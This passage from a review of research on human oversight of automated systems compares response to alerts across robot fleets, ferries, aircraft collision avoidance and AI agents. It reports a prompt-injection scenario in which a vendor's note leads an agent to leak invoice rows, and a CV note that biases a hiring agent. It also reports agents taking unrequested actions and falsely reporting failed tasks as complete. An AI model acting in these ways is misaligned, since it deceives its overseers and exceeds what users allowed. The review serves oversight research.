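| 6 | Yes | 0.2 s (not significant) |
| 3 | No | 1.0 s |
| 6 | No | 2.3 s |

With warnings, participants responded to six robots about as quickly as to three, but without warnings the larger group was noticeably harder to supervise. With six robots, the median number of complete stops was two without warnings and zero with them. Robots also corrected a median of 18% of their own drifts when there were six robots and no warnings, compared with 0% in the other conditions, probably because participants had not reached them in time.

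Bahodi and colleagues kept the total number of anomalies the same whether participants supervised three robots or six, so each of the six drifted half as often as each of the three. Participants with six robots had more to monitor but the same number of problems to solve. In a real fleet, twice as many robots would usually mean twice as many problems, some of which would have to wait for the operator, so the experiment doesn't show that warnings let one person supervise twice as many robots. The researchers cite work on "fan-out", the number of robots one person can manage, in which accounting for waiting times reduced the predicted number by 36% to 67%. The warnings in the experiment were also always right, so participants never had to check whether one was false.

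Participants rated the robots' automation as more capable when they supervised six robots, possibly because each robot went wrong less often. In the condition without warnings, they also saw more robots recover by themselves. People who overlook anomalies may therefore come to think better of the machines, at least when the anomalies resolve without harm.

The drone experiment by Dulchinos and colleagues, described earlier, gives a different reason to be careful about counting machines, because the number of drones in trouble was a poor guide to the amount of work. In the "low complexity" trials, one of the four drones had a fast-draining battery, and the recommended response took two commands because another drone had to take over its route. In the "high complexity" trials, worsening visibility affected all four drones, but one command could land them all.

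The pilots reported a low workload even without the software assistant, so they may have had enough time to notice the problems themselves. This may help explain why the assistant made no significant difference.

Dulchinos and colleagues recorded when a pilot first opened a possible response and when the pilot ordered it, a method other researchers could copy. An assistant that helps pilots notice a problem should shorten the time before they open a response, and one that helps them decide should shorten the time between opening it and ordering it. A single response time combines the two intervals, so a gain in one could hide a loss in the other.

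### One ferry or three

*Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology in which 32 people supervised simulated passenger ferries from a control room on shore. Half were licensed navigators and half regularly played video games. They supervised either one or three ferries, and each made two interventions under a strict time limit. Performance was worse with three ferries, with less time and without a decision-support system. Neither group did better overall.

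Cheng, Veitch and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations*, used data from the same experiment to study collisions. The simulated ferry is a copy of a real one built to cross a 100-metre canal in Trondheim. As it crossed, it stopped to let one boat pass, which left it in the path of a second. If the operator did nothing, the second boat would hit the ferry either 20 or 60 seconds after the hazard began. Sometimes the operator received a warning to take over, and sometimes she had to notice the danger herself. The table shows the share of operators who took control before a collision.

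| Ferries and traffic | Warning | Time budget of 20 s | Time budget of 60 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ferry, light traffic | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| One ferry, light traffic | No | 75% | 100% |
| Three ferries, heavy traffic | Yes | 75% | 100% |
| Three ferries, heavy traffic | No | 0% | 100% |

With 60 seconds, all operators took over in time. With 20 seconds, most still did so when they had no warning or when they supervised three ferries, but none did when both conditions applied. A test that changed only one condition at a time would have missed this. The warning also helped much more when operators had 20 seconds and three ferries, raising the share who took over in time from 0% to 75%.

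These percentages are very imprecise because the 32 people made at most two interventions each, which left only a handful of trials for each combination. The experiment also cannot show how much of the difficulty came from the extra ferries. Operators with one ferry had fewer than ten other boats to watch, while those with three had fifteen, and the heavier traffic alone might have slowed them down.

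Some operators took control before a collision but too late to respond adequately, so their first action overstated their readiness, much as it does in cars. Cheng and colleagues counted a takeover as adequate only if both boats were still further from the ferry than the combined length of the two vessels, or about 15 metres. By their estimate, 69% of takeovers met this standard with a 60-second time budget, and 20% did with 20 seconds. Ten ferries collided before the operator took over, and three more collided afterwards.

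The ferry results are not encouraging for plans to have one person supervise many vessels. Christensen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no published demonstration in which one operator had reliably supervised several vessels in realistic conditions. The experiments with robots, drones and ferries covered three to six machines per person, far fewer than Waymo's 43 vehicles per assistant, although Waymo's assistants do not have to watch for problems.

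### Waiting for something to happen

Operators of reliable systems may go for hours without an anomaly, and their attention could drift. In a limited test of this, participants in the ferry experiment watched the ferries cross the canal by themselves for either 5 or 30 minutes before the hazard. The longer wait affected how bored they felt, but Veitch and colleagues found only minor effects on performance.

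The analysis by Cheng and colleagues also shows no clear sign of a decline in detection. The length of the wait had no significant effect on whether participants said they had noticed the danger in advance, or on how long they took to take control. Among those who took over in time, people who had waited longer kept a good distance from both boats somewhat more often. With the 20-second time budget, half of them did so, compared with none of those who had waited 5 minutes. With the 60-second budget, the shares were 33% and 25%. These groups were tiny, so the difference may well be due to chance, but it does not suggest that boredom made people worse at steering.

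Cheng and colleagues nevertheless recommend considering suitable activities to keep operators alert. The experiment provides little evidence for or against this advice, because it may have ended too early. The researchers chose 30 minutes for the longer wait because psychological studies suggested that people lose vigilance after 20 to 30 minutes, so the wait ended at about the time they would have expected a decline to begin. Participants also had moving boats to look at and knew they were in an experiment. A night shift with a fleet that almost never fails would be a much harder test of vigilance.

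### Why short sessions probably flatter operators

In the robot experiment, about 30 anomalies occurred in two and a half minutes, an even higher rate than in the false-alarm experiments described earlier. When anomalies are frequent, people get practice and learn what to expect. In the driving experiments, people took over about 1 second faster the second time than the first, and about half a second faster when they could predict the request. Most of the studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed (92 of 129) tested the same people in several conditions, so many of the averages include practised takeovers. One second can matter a lot. In the earlier example, with a 5-second lead time, the share of late responses would increase from 20% to about 35% if the median response time rose from 3 to 4 seconds.

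Participants are also awake and in their seats, while an operator at work may have left the room or be dealing with another problem when the alert sounds.

Some differences may make laboratory responses slower. Drivers in a simulator know they cannot get hurt, so they may feel less need to hurry. Nearly all the driving studies used simulators, and only five used a real car. The students who supervised robots had just completed a short tutorial, while a professional might know where to look. On balance, practice and the expectation of an anomaly probably make laboratory responses faster than those in routine operation, especially for the first anomaly after a long quiet period.

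Properly testing how operators respond to a first anomaly takes many participants. Each person can provide only one result, because after experiencing an anomaly she is no longer unprepared for one. If 32 people each supervised a system for a full shift and 3 of them missed the only anomaly, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 25%. Researchers would need hundreds of shifts to measure the rate precisely, and thousands to check whether a system meets a limit as strict as the 0.1% that Sherry and Bashatah proposed for aircraft.

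## Experiments with people overseeing AI agents

A person who supervises a software agent reads text or code instead of watching a machine move, so errors can be harder to see. A ferry drifting into another boat's path is visible on a map, but code that ignores refunds looks much like code that subtracts them. The agent's own report may not reveal the error either. In tests of a desktop agent described in *CURA* (2026), 64 of 71 failed runs ended with a message that the task was complete, and none ended with the agent declaring failure.

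Agents can also act faster than anyone can read. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures, lists 60 cases, out of 695, in which the user had no timely chance to intervene. In 54 of the 60, the user got control back only after a consequential action had begun or finished.

### Approving each action

Most experiments test approval, in which the agent waits for permission before each important action, or the review of finished work. Both are easier to control than on-the-loop oversight, but they leave out the time pressure of an agent that keeps acting while the operator reads. The experiments are still informative, because an operator who receives an alert also has to read a record and judge whether something is wrong.

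*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested approval prompts on 80 unpaid volunteers. In one scenario, an agent is allowed to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead it to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and it later asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows where the file's contents came from. Each volunteer used one type of prompt and judged six harmful and six legitimate requests.

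| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 s |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show their combined effect | 24% | 86% | 33 s |

Volunteers with more information approved fewer harmful requests but took longer. It is unclear whether the arrangement of the facts also matters. After statistical adjustment, the last prompt reduced harmful approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points compared with the log (95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more).

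Half of the requests were harmful, far more than most agents would produce. If only 1 in 100 were harmful and people behaved the same way, then out of every 1,000 requests, a reviewer using the last prompt would refuse about 8 of the 10 harmful ones and about 140 of the 990 legitimate ones. She would probably become less strict long before she had reviewed 1,000 requests.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without a software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. One group had to approve every action. For another group, an AI model allowed eight harmless actions and referred the other ten to the user, including all seven unrequested ones. The model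 therefore had no misses and a predictive value of 70%. Yet this group approved 46% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% in the group that saw every action, so removing eight harmless prompts did not make people stricter about the rest.

A third group wrote standing rules in advance. They mostly told the agent to ask each time, then approved 67% of the unrequested actions it asked about. Some of these approvals were not clearly mistakes, since nearly everyone let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would welcome. Excluding that action, the approval rates were 40% with the model, 32% for those who saw everything and 61% for those who wrote rules.

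People who check an agent's output carefully do not necessarily check its actions carefully. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code often approved at least one type of action without a close look.

### Finding silent defects in code

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied what people do when an agent's work seems finished. Their 36 participants, aged 19 to 35, knew at least basic Python. Each used a coding agent to write six short functions, in two rounds of three. In each round, one function was correct, one had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and one had a silent defect that passed the checks. The code had to pass them before participants could move on, but the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants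 could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, and question the agent.

The researchers distinguished three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how confident and thorough people feel, which participants rated from 1 to 5 after each task. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly do to check the work, such as reading the code or running tests. Effective oversight is whether they find and fix the defect.

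Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. The rate varied greatly between tasks, while confidence hardly changed.

| Task | Silent defect | Fixed | Mean confidence | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping classes | Also merged back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 | 4.1 | 8.7 min |
| List who attended each class | Dropped people from their second class | 3 of 12 | 4.1 | 7.3 min |
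| Report each machine's status | Kept the first reading listed, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.0 | 7.9 min |
| Order a waiting list | Kept a member's first listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.3 | 6.4 min |
| Merge duplicate tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 | 3.8 | 10.1 min |
| Add up members' bills | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.5 | 6.1 min |

Each rate is rough because there were only about 12 attempts per task, but chance is unlikely to explain a range from 8% to 75%. Participants failed to fix the defect in 43 attempts and rated their confidence at 4 or 5 in 34 of those, so asking them whether they were sure would have revealed very little.

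Inactivity does not explain the misses, since participants did more than run the required check in 65 of the 71 attempts (92%). In 40, they tested something specific to the task's requirements. The results exposed the defect in 35 attempts, and participants recognised it in 30 and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more defects by other routes, so only 39% of attempts succeeded.

Participants most often missed the billing defect because they ran checks that were too general, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. These checks could miss the defect. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would expose it, because the total should be zero. In five attempts, participants produced evidence of the defect but misread it.

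Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Longer checking may have helped them catch it, but fixing a defect also takes time. Participants also rated themselves as more thorough when they caught the defect (4.1 versus 3.5), but they gave these ratings after the task, so finding the defect may have made them feel more thorough.

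The failed check worked as an alert, and participants readily recognised the defects it exposed. It may also have made them more careful for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 results came from six people, so the evidence for this effect is only suggestive.

Between the rounds, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, although their confidence stayed about the same. One participant said the results had made them suspect a trap. The first-round figure is therefore a better guide to how people behave when they have no reason to expect a defect. Programming skill also seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but these groups had only six and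 seven people, respectively. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

### Making the agent's work easier to check

A better display might help people find errors without reading everything. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues tested this in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026). The agent, Magentic-UI, uses a web browser and logs its steps with screenshots.

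In the first study, participants used the ordinary display. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six cases the agent had estimated a child's ticket price it could not find. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer.

The second study compared three kinds of summary for finished tasks. Participants detected 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a "specification" that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People often accepted a wrong answer because the steps seemed reasonable, which may be why the flowchart did worst. But the tasks differed between summaries, so those shown with the flowchart may have been harder.

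The third study was a fairer test. The researchers built a new interface that linked the specification to the full log, and compared it with the ordinary log. Twelve new participants judged four answers with each interface, with about five minutes per answer. Half the answers were wrong. Overall accuracy was 73% with the ordinary log and 77% with the new interface. The first two rows below show counts inferred from the published averages.

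| Result | Ordinary log | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers detected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Mean time when detecting a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Mean confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new interface did not help participants detect more errors. The whole gain in accuracy came from two correct answers that they would otherwise have rejected. Participants seemed to find errors faster, but the confidence interval for that difference includes zero. The rise in misplaced confidence is slightly better supported, since its interval just excludes zero.

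The interface put a green tick beside each requirement recorded as met in the agent's log, even if the log was wrong. A false tick is like a detector's failure to alert during an anomaly, and it could encourage the same unjustified reliance. The researchers suspect that the ticks contributed to the extra confidence.

The agent in the third study ran on GPT-5. More capable agents should make fewer mistakes, but those that remain may be harder to spot, and reviewers would have less practice finding them.

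### Few studies time the response to an alert

No 2026 user study of AI agents seems to have timed responses to alerts as driving studies do, although several come close.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 people tasks with agents that an attacker had compromised. In one task, a hidden note in a CV made the agent favour that candidate. Some participants saw a single notice at the start, some saw a constant reminder, and some got an alert that interrupted them when the agent's output was suspicious. Afterwards, 8.6% of the first group, 20% of the second and 25% of the third said they had noticed, or might have noticed, something unusual.

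Three-quarters of the people who got the interrupting alert reported nothing odd, although they had to acknowledge it before continuing. A record of their clicks would have shown a response to every alert. The paper gives two conflicting sets of group sizes, which makes the small difference between the reminder and the alert hard to judge.

Yan measured time only as a total for each session. Participants spent an average of 120 seconds on the ten prompts the model chose, or 12 seconds each. Those who approved every action spent about 8 seconds per prompt. The agent waited for their answers, so these times do not show whether anyone could have stopped a running agent. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) records where people intervene in an agent's sequence of actions, which is different from how quickly they respond.

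The largest study with real alerts took place in August 2024 on Alibaba's shopping platform Taobao. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 302 customer-service workers who supervised an AI agent with 345 who handled every chat themselves. The supervisors also handled chats of their own. Software flagged the agent's chats when they seemed likely to fail, and the worker then took over.

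These takeovers preserved service quality when the agent could not solve the problem, but worked less well when the customer was already frustrated. In those cases workers sent fewer messages and made less effort to find a solution. Wang and colleagues think the alert often came too late, after frustration had built up. This is plausible, but frustrated customers may be harder to satisfy however early the worker steps in, and the experiment did not randomize the timing of alerts.

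The detector in *CURA* gave a median warning of 31 steps. If an agent takes 2 seconds per step, that is about a minute, and half of the warnings would be shorter. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the median reviewer with a full log took 39 seconds to decide, which would leave about 20 seconds to notice the alert, open the log and stop the agent. This calculation combines results from two separate tests, so an experiment is still needed to check it.

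### Planted errors

Employers may want to know whether reviewers are still paying attention after months of approving an agent's work. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing agents erodes the skills it requires, and they suggest ways to detect the decline. Their position paper does not test these methods, but the experiments above give some idea of how they would work.

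One suggestion is to plant known errors, or "canaries", in the agent's output and see whether the reviewer catches them. This comes closest to measuring effective oversight. A reviewer who catches all 20 of 20 planted errors is probably still reading, and her employer can be 95% confident that she catches at least 86% of similar errors.

Real errors may be quite different from planted ones. An employer that tested the participants in *Looks Fine to Me* would have measured a detection rate of 75% with errors like the ignored refunds, but 8% with errors like the merged classes. Planted errors may also be easy to recognise, or so common that they keep the reviewer unusually alert. As with unnecessary interventions, the employer must also count how much good work the reviewer rejects.

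A single miss is weak evidence that a reviewer is doing badly, because someone who catches 90% of planted errors still has about a 65% chance of missing at least one in a set of ten. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a miss could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining, but applying this rule to every miss would often flag good reviewers. Scores from many shifts would be more useful, and could replace the fatigue curve that Turan had to assume for the simulated reviewer.

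A planted error also tests only part of an overseer's job. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) separates monitoring, which it treats as signal detection, from intervention, which requires planning and action. A reviewer may spot every error in a finished document but be unable to stop an agent before it sends the next document.

### Review time and task complexity

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking how long reviews take. It could be a warning sign if reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or if complex work takes no longer to review than simple work.

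A very short review can be strong evidence of a problem, since nobody can check 500 lines of unfamiliar code in ten seconds, but a long review is much weaker evidence of careful checking. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants spent 8.7 minutes on the class-merging task and 6.1 on the billing task, yet fixed the class-merging defect far less often. A long review may mean that the reviewer was confused, or that she left the window open while doing something else.

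Reviews can also get shorter for good reasons. In the approval experiment, people who saw the facts arranged by their combined effect decided faster than people who saw the log, without approving more harmful requests. Experienced reviewers may also be faster because they know where to look. The employer would therefore need to compare similar tasks and check whether detection had also changed.

### Disagreement rates

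If a reviewer objects to an agent's work less and less often, she may be checking it less, or the agent may have improved. The objection rate alone cannot show which. Suppose an agent makes errors in 10% of tasks, and the reviewer catches 80% of them and never objects to correct work. She then objects to 8% of tasks. If the rate is 1.6% a year later, the agent's error rate may have fallen to 2%, or she may be catching only 16% of its errors.

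| What changed | Tasks with errors | Errors caught | Disagreement rate | Tasks with errors she misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10% | 80% | 8% | 2% |
| The agent improved | 2% | 80% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| The reviewer stopped checking carefully | 10% | 16% | 1.6% | 8.4% |

The last two rows have the same disagreement rate, but the reviewer misses 21 times as many errors in one as in the other. Interviews and a survey in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that the row with more missed errors is realistic. People described clicking through familiar prompts when they were tired or short of time, so a long run of approvals may not mean that they trust the agent more.

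A high disagreement rate can also mislead. Half of the requests in the approval experiment were harmful, so someone deciding by coin toss would, on average, have refused the right number of requests but approved half of the harmful ones.

Planted errors can make disagreement rates more informative. If a reviewer catches 60% of planted errors and finds real errors in 3% of the agent's other work, the true error rate is probably about 5%, which means she is missing errors in about 2% of tasks. This estimate holds only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones. An independent audit of a random sample of approved work would test that assumption.

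Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could use such data to monitor staff for other purposes, and that a measure can lose its value once people try to score well on it. Reviewers can leave a file open longer if their employer tracks review time, or object to trivial details if it tracks disagreement. Planted errors are harder to game, although reviewers might warn each other about them.

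## Records of alerts and responses in routine operation

Operating records cover trained staff doing their ordinary work, where the consequences are real and anomalies are as rare as usual. They therefore avoid the main weakness of laboratory sessions, in which volunteers expect something to go wrong every few minutes.

Records from routine operation have no control group, so if staff respond more slowly in a control room with more false alarms, the cause could be the alarms, the traffic or the training. Alert logs also omit anomalies that the detector missed. A false alarm can be hard to tell from a real anomaly that the operator dealt with in time, since nothing bad happens in either case. Companies keep most of their records private, but aviation has some of the best public ones because ground radar can pick up both an aircraft's alerts and its movements without the airline's help.

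### The pilot that TCAS assumes

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS, warns pilots when another aircraft is on course to hit theirs. Once a second it queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and projects their paths in a straight line, as Kuchar and Drumm explain in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (2007). If it predicts a collision within 20 to 48 seconds, depending on altitude, a voice says "traffic, traffic". If the danger persists, a resolution advisory follows 15 to 35 seconds before the predicted collision, telling the pilot to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. The pilot should then switch off the autopilot and fly the manoeuvre by hand.

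A resolution advisory is much like a takeover request, except that it specifies the maneuver, so the pilot doesn't have to work out what is wrong or choose a response. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate by data link so that one aircraft is directed to climb and the other to descend.

To choose the manoeuvre, TCAS simulates a standard pilot who does nothing for 5 seconds and then accelerates upwards or downwards at 0.25 g until the aircraft reaches the required vertical speed, which is 1,500 feet per minute for an ordinary climb advisory. TCAS picks the gentlest manoeuvre that would give this pilot enough separation, so a slower pilot gets less separation.

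Suppose an aircraft in level flight gets a climb advisory 15 seconds before a predicted collision. If the pilot responds as TCAS assumes, starting the climb after 5 seconds, the aircraft will be about 210 feet higher at the predicted time of collision. If she starts after 10 seconds, it will be only about 85 feet higher. Safety analysts count a near mid-air collision when two aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally, so the 5-second delay could be enough to cause one.

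### What pilots did over Boston and Europe

Kuchar and Drumm's laboratory recorded resolution advisories around Boston from June 2005 to January 2006. It recorded 1,725 over about 190 days and 200,000 flight hours, or one per 116 flight hours. Only 13% of the responses to climb advisories were as prompt and strong as TCAS assumes. In 63% of cases the pilot manoeuvred in the right direction but too slowly or too gently, and in 24% the aircraft went the wrong way.

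Many of these advisories were probably unnecessary. The rate was about ten times that in European airspace around airports. Kuchar and Drumm attribute the difference partly to the American practice of letting pilots keep their own distance by eye in good weather. TCAS cannot detect whether a pilot has the other aircraft in sight, so it may sound an alert when two aircraft are safely approaching parallel runways. Some pilots who went the wrong way had probably seen the other aircraft and decided they didn't need the advice.

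Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, did a similar study for Eurocontrol, the European air navigation organisation. They examined 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least 8 seconds, taken from a year of radar data covering more than nine million flight hours in the busiest part of European airspace. They scored the responses by a strict method and a lenient one. The strict method compares the aircraft's vertical speed after 8 seconds with the speed that the advisory requires. The lenient method compares the change in vertical speed with the change that the standard pilot could have made by then, with some allowance for measurement error.

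| Response to climb advisories | Boston | Europe, strict method | Europe, lenient method |
|---|---|---|---|
| As required | 13% | 22% | 30% |
| Too weak or too late | 63% | 57% | 41% |
| No measurable response | not separated | not separated | 24% |
| Wrong direction | 24% | 18% | 3% |
| Too strong | not separated | 3% | 3% |

The choice of method affects the results even more when all types of advisory are combined. By the strict method, pilots had followed 38% of advisories after 8 seconds and flown against 34%. By the lenient method, the figures were 55% and 1%.

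Level-off advisories explain most of this difference, since they produced about nine in ten of the strict method's "opposite" responses. An aircraft typically gets one when it is climbing or descending quickly towards its assigned altitude and another aircraft is at the next level. The average vertical speed when the advisory was issued was above 2,100 feet per minute. The standard pilot would wait 5 seconds and then slow the climb for 3 seconds, reducing its rate by about 1,450 feet per minute. The aircraft would still be climbing at about 650 feet per minute, so the strict method could count even a textbook response as disobeying the advisory.

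Michalski and Drozdowski suspect that the strict method counts too many opposite responses, but they want data from the aircraft to confirm this. Airlines' flight recordings contain such data, but researchers generally can't get them for logistical, commercial and legal reasons. IATA, the airlines' trade association, planned to add the lenient measure in 2025 to a dashboard for airlines that share their data.

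By either method, pilots flew at most about a third of climb and descend advisories as required, however long the researchers waited before measuring. Radar timing is unlikely to have made the pilots look worse than they were. The radar system updated every 4 seconds and the alert messages had no time stamp, so some pilots had up to 4 seconds longer to respond than the scoring assumed. Lag in the measured vertical speed, however, would make them look worse.

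### Slow responses and missing ones

The European data also allow a rough check of the log-normal model of response times, in which everyone eventually responds. By the lenient method, 63 of 270 pilots (23%) had shown no measurable response to a climb or descend advisory after 8 seconds. If response times were log-normal with a sigma of 0.6, as in the earlier examples, about two-thirds of those 63 pilots would have responded by 12 seconds.

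Very few of the 63 pilots responded later. After 12 seconds, the advisory was still active for 41 of them. One of these had begun a weak response in the right direction, 36 still showed no response, and 4 had gone the wrong way. Some of the other 22 may have responded just before their advisory ended, but even if all of them had, the share who responded would be well below two-thirds. Most of the pilots who hadn't responded were therefore probably not just slow. They may have decided against the manoeuvre, followed a controller's instruction instead, or failed to take in the alert, and a few more seconds would have helped little.

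Radar data cannot distinguish these explanations, and the study did not look into pilots' reasons. Michalski and Drozdowski found that pilots often failed to follow climb and descend advisories at high altitude as well as low, which they think contradicts the common belief that pilots ignore advisories at low altitude because they can see the other aircraft. Similarly, the online summary *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* reports no significant difference between altitude bands.

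Seeing the other aircraft may still partly explain why pilots don't follow advisories. By the strict method, pilots flew against 18 of 61 climb advisories (30%) below about 10,000 feet and 8 of 87 (9%) above it. It could be that seeing the other aircraft leads some pilots to fly the wrong way, while something else causes so many to respond weakly.

Repeated false alarms are an unlikely explanation in Europe. The study recorded 1,256 first advisories, roughly one per 7,000 flight hours. A pilot who flies 800 hours a year would get one about every nine years, too seldom to learn from experience that they are usually unnecessary. Lack of practice seems more plausible. Around Boston, where advisories were far more frequent, unnecessary ones may well have influenced pilots, but local procedures differ, so the two places are hard to compare.

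By the lenient method, airline pilots followed 59% of advisories and business-jet pilots followed 40%. Airlines may train their crews better, but business jets may also fly where advisories are less useful, and the study did not adjust for this.

### Does following the advice help?

Radar analysts cannot assign some crews to ignore an advisory, as researchers could in an experiment, so they have to compare whatever the pilots happened to do. In a small sample of close encounters with a descend advisory, the average vertical distance between the aircraft as they passed was 407 feet when the pilot followed it (4 encounters), 295 feet when the response was too weak (12 encounters), and 60 feet when the pilot went the wrong way (2 encounters).

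For advisories that told a climbing pilot to level off, the pattern was reversed. Aircraft whose pilots followed the advice passed 615 feet apart on average, and those whose pilots apparently did the opposite passed 872 feet apart. Most of the "opposite" responses were late ones, and the aircraft often did not reach their closest point until long after the alert. The other aircraft's movements and the starting distance also affected how far apart they passed. Neither comparison therefore isolates the effect of the pilot's response, and this one does not justify ignoring the advisories.

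Records can help analysts estimate the risk of accidents that are too rare for a simple count to give a reliable rate. After a mid-air collision over Germany in 2002, Eurocontrol looked for encounters in which an aircraft flew against the advisory from its collision-avoidance system, TCAS, the system failed to reverse the advice, and the aircraft collided or came close. It found ten, including the 2002 collision. From the flight hours examined, it estimated that this type of encounter happened more than fifty times a year in Europe and would cause a collision about once every four years.

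The problem arose partly because TCAS evaluated its advice on the assumption that the pilot was following it. Eurocontrol proposed that the software check the aircraft's actual vertical movement and drop that assumption if the movement did not match the advice. Designers of other supervised systems could likewise have the software check whether the operator has acted, not just whether the alert has sounded.

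### Alerts that could not sound

A response rate covers only the alerts that the operator received, so Michalski and Drozdowski also checked whether TCAS was working, using status messages from 122,068 airline flights over 14 days. On 1,715 flights (1.4%) it was broken, switched off or absent for more than 5 minutes. On another 696 (0.6%) it was in a mode that gives the first warning but no resolution advisory. The second count excludes short periods and low altitudes, where pilots sometimes choose this mode to avoid unwanted alerts near parallel runways.

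About one flight in 50 lacked full TCAS protection for at least part of the journey, though an alert log would show these flights as uneventful. Fourteen aircraft reported that TCAS was out of service on all 14 days, although European rules usually allow no more than 10 days. Some of the reports may have come from faulty transponders, but a crew might not notice that TCAS is in the wrong mode, because the display still shows nearby traffic.

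### Air traffic controllers and the "cry wolf" effect

Air traffic controllers have similar software, called conflict alert, that warns them when two aircraft are about to come closer together than the rules allow, usually 3 to 5 miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, used real alerts to test whether false alarms make controllers ignore true ones or respond to them late.

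Wickens and colleagues examined the radar tracks around 497 alerts at five US control centres. For each alert, they determined whether it was true, whether an aircraft then changed its path (which they took as the controller's response), how long that took, and whether the aircraft came too close to each other (a loss of separation). They found that 47% of the alerts were false. Centres with a higher share of false alerts did not have more unanswered true alerts, slower responses or more losses of separation, so they concluded that there was no sign of a cry-wolf effect. They also found that controllers often acted before the alert appeared.

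In the laboratory, by contrast, false alarms clearly reduced compliance. Controllers differ from the laboratory volunteers in several ways that could explain the different results. Slightly more than half of the controllers' alerts were true, so alerts were well worth checking. Controllers could also check them quickly on the radar screen, and access to raw data had also made volunteers far less likely to ignore alarms.

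The early responses suggest another reason. A controller watches the traffic continuously, so the alert is a backup to her own judgement. If she has already seen the conflict, her response does not depend on whether she trusts the software. The result may therefore generalize poorly to a robotaxi assistant, who sees nothing until a request arrives.

The study could also have missed a modest effect. It had roughly 260 true alerts, or about 50 per centre on average, so chance could easily hide a difference of 10 percentage points in response rates between two centres. Centres with more false alerts might also have had more experienced staff or different traffic. Because the study compared centres, it does not show how one controller's behaviour changes after a week with many false alerts.

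Other records suggest that false alerts can be much more common than 47%.

| Records | Type of alert | Share false or unneeded |
|---|---|---|
| Five US en-route centres | Conflict | 47% |
| US en-route facilities | Conflict | 62% |
| US en-route facilities | Aircraft too low | 91% |
| US facilities near airports | Conflict | 44% |
| US facilities near airports | Aircraft too low | 61% |
| West African upper airspace | Conflict | over 99% |

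The middle four rows are estimates of nuisance alerts from Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*. Nuisance alerts can include alerts that are technically correct but tell the controller nothing useful. The estimates draw on how long alerts lasted, how many got a response and when the response came. This is a sensible way to measure how many alerts controllers found useful, but a poor way to look for a cry-wolf effect. If controllers ignored a true alert because they had lost faith in the software, the method might count it as a nuisance.

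The last row comes from *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024), in which experts reviewed all 315 conflict alerts that one system issued over 11 months and judged 313 to be false. Controllers got about one alert a day but a true one only every five or six months. The American finding of no cry-wolf effect may not hold where dismissing every alert would be right more than 99% of the time.

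### Driverless taxis

Public records for driverless taxis are much sparser. Waymo's figure of about 70 assistants for 3,000 vehicles covers staffing, not alerts or responses. If an average request takes one minute of an assistant's time, 70 assistants could handle at most 4,200 requests an hour. They would reach that limit if each vehicle sent a request about every 43 minutes, but would be idle nearly all the time if each sent one a day.

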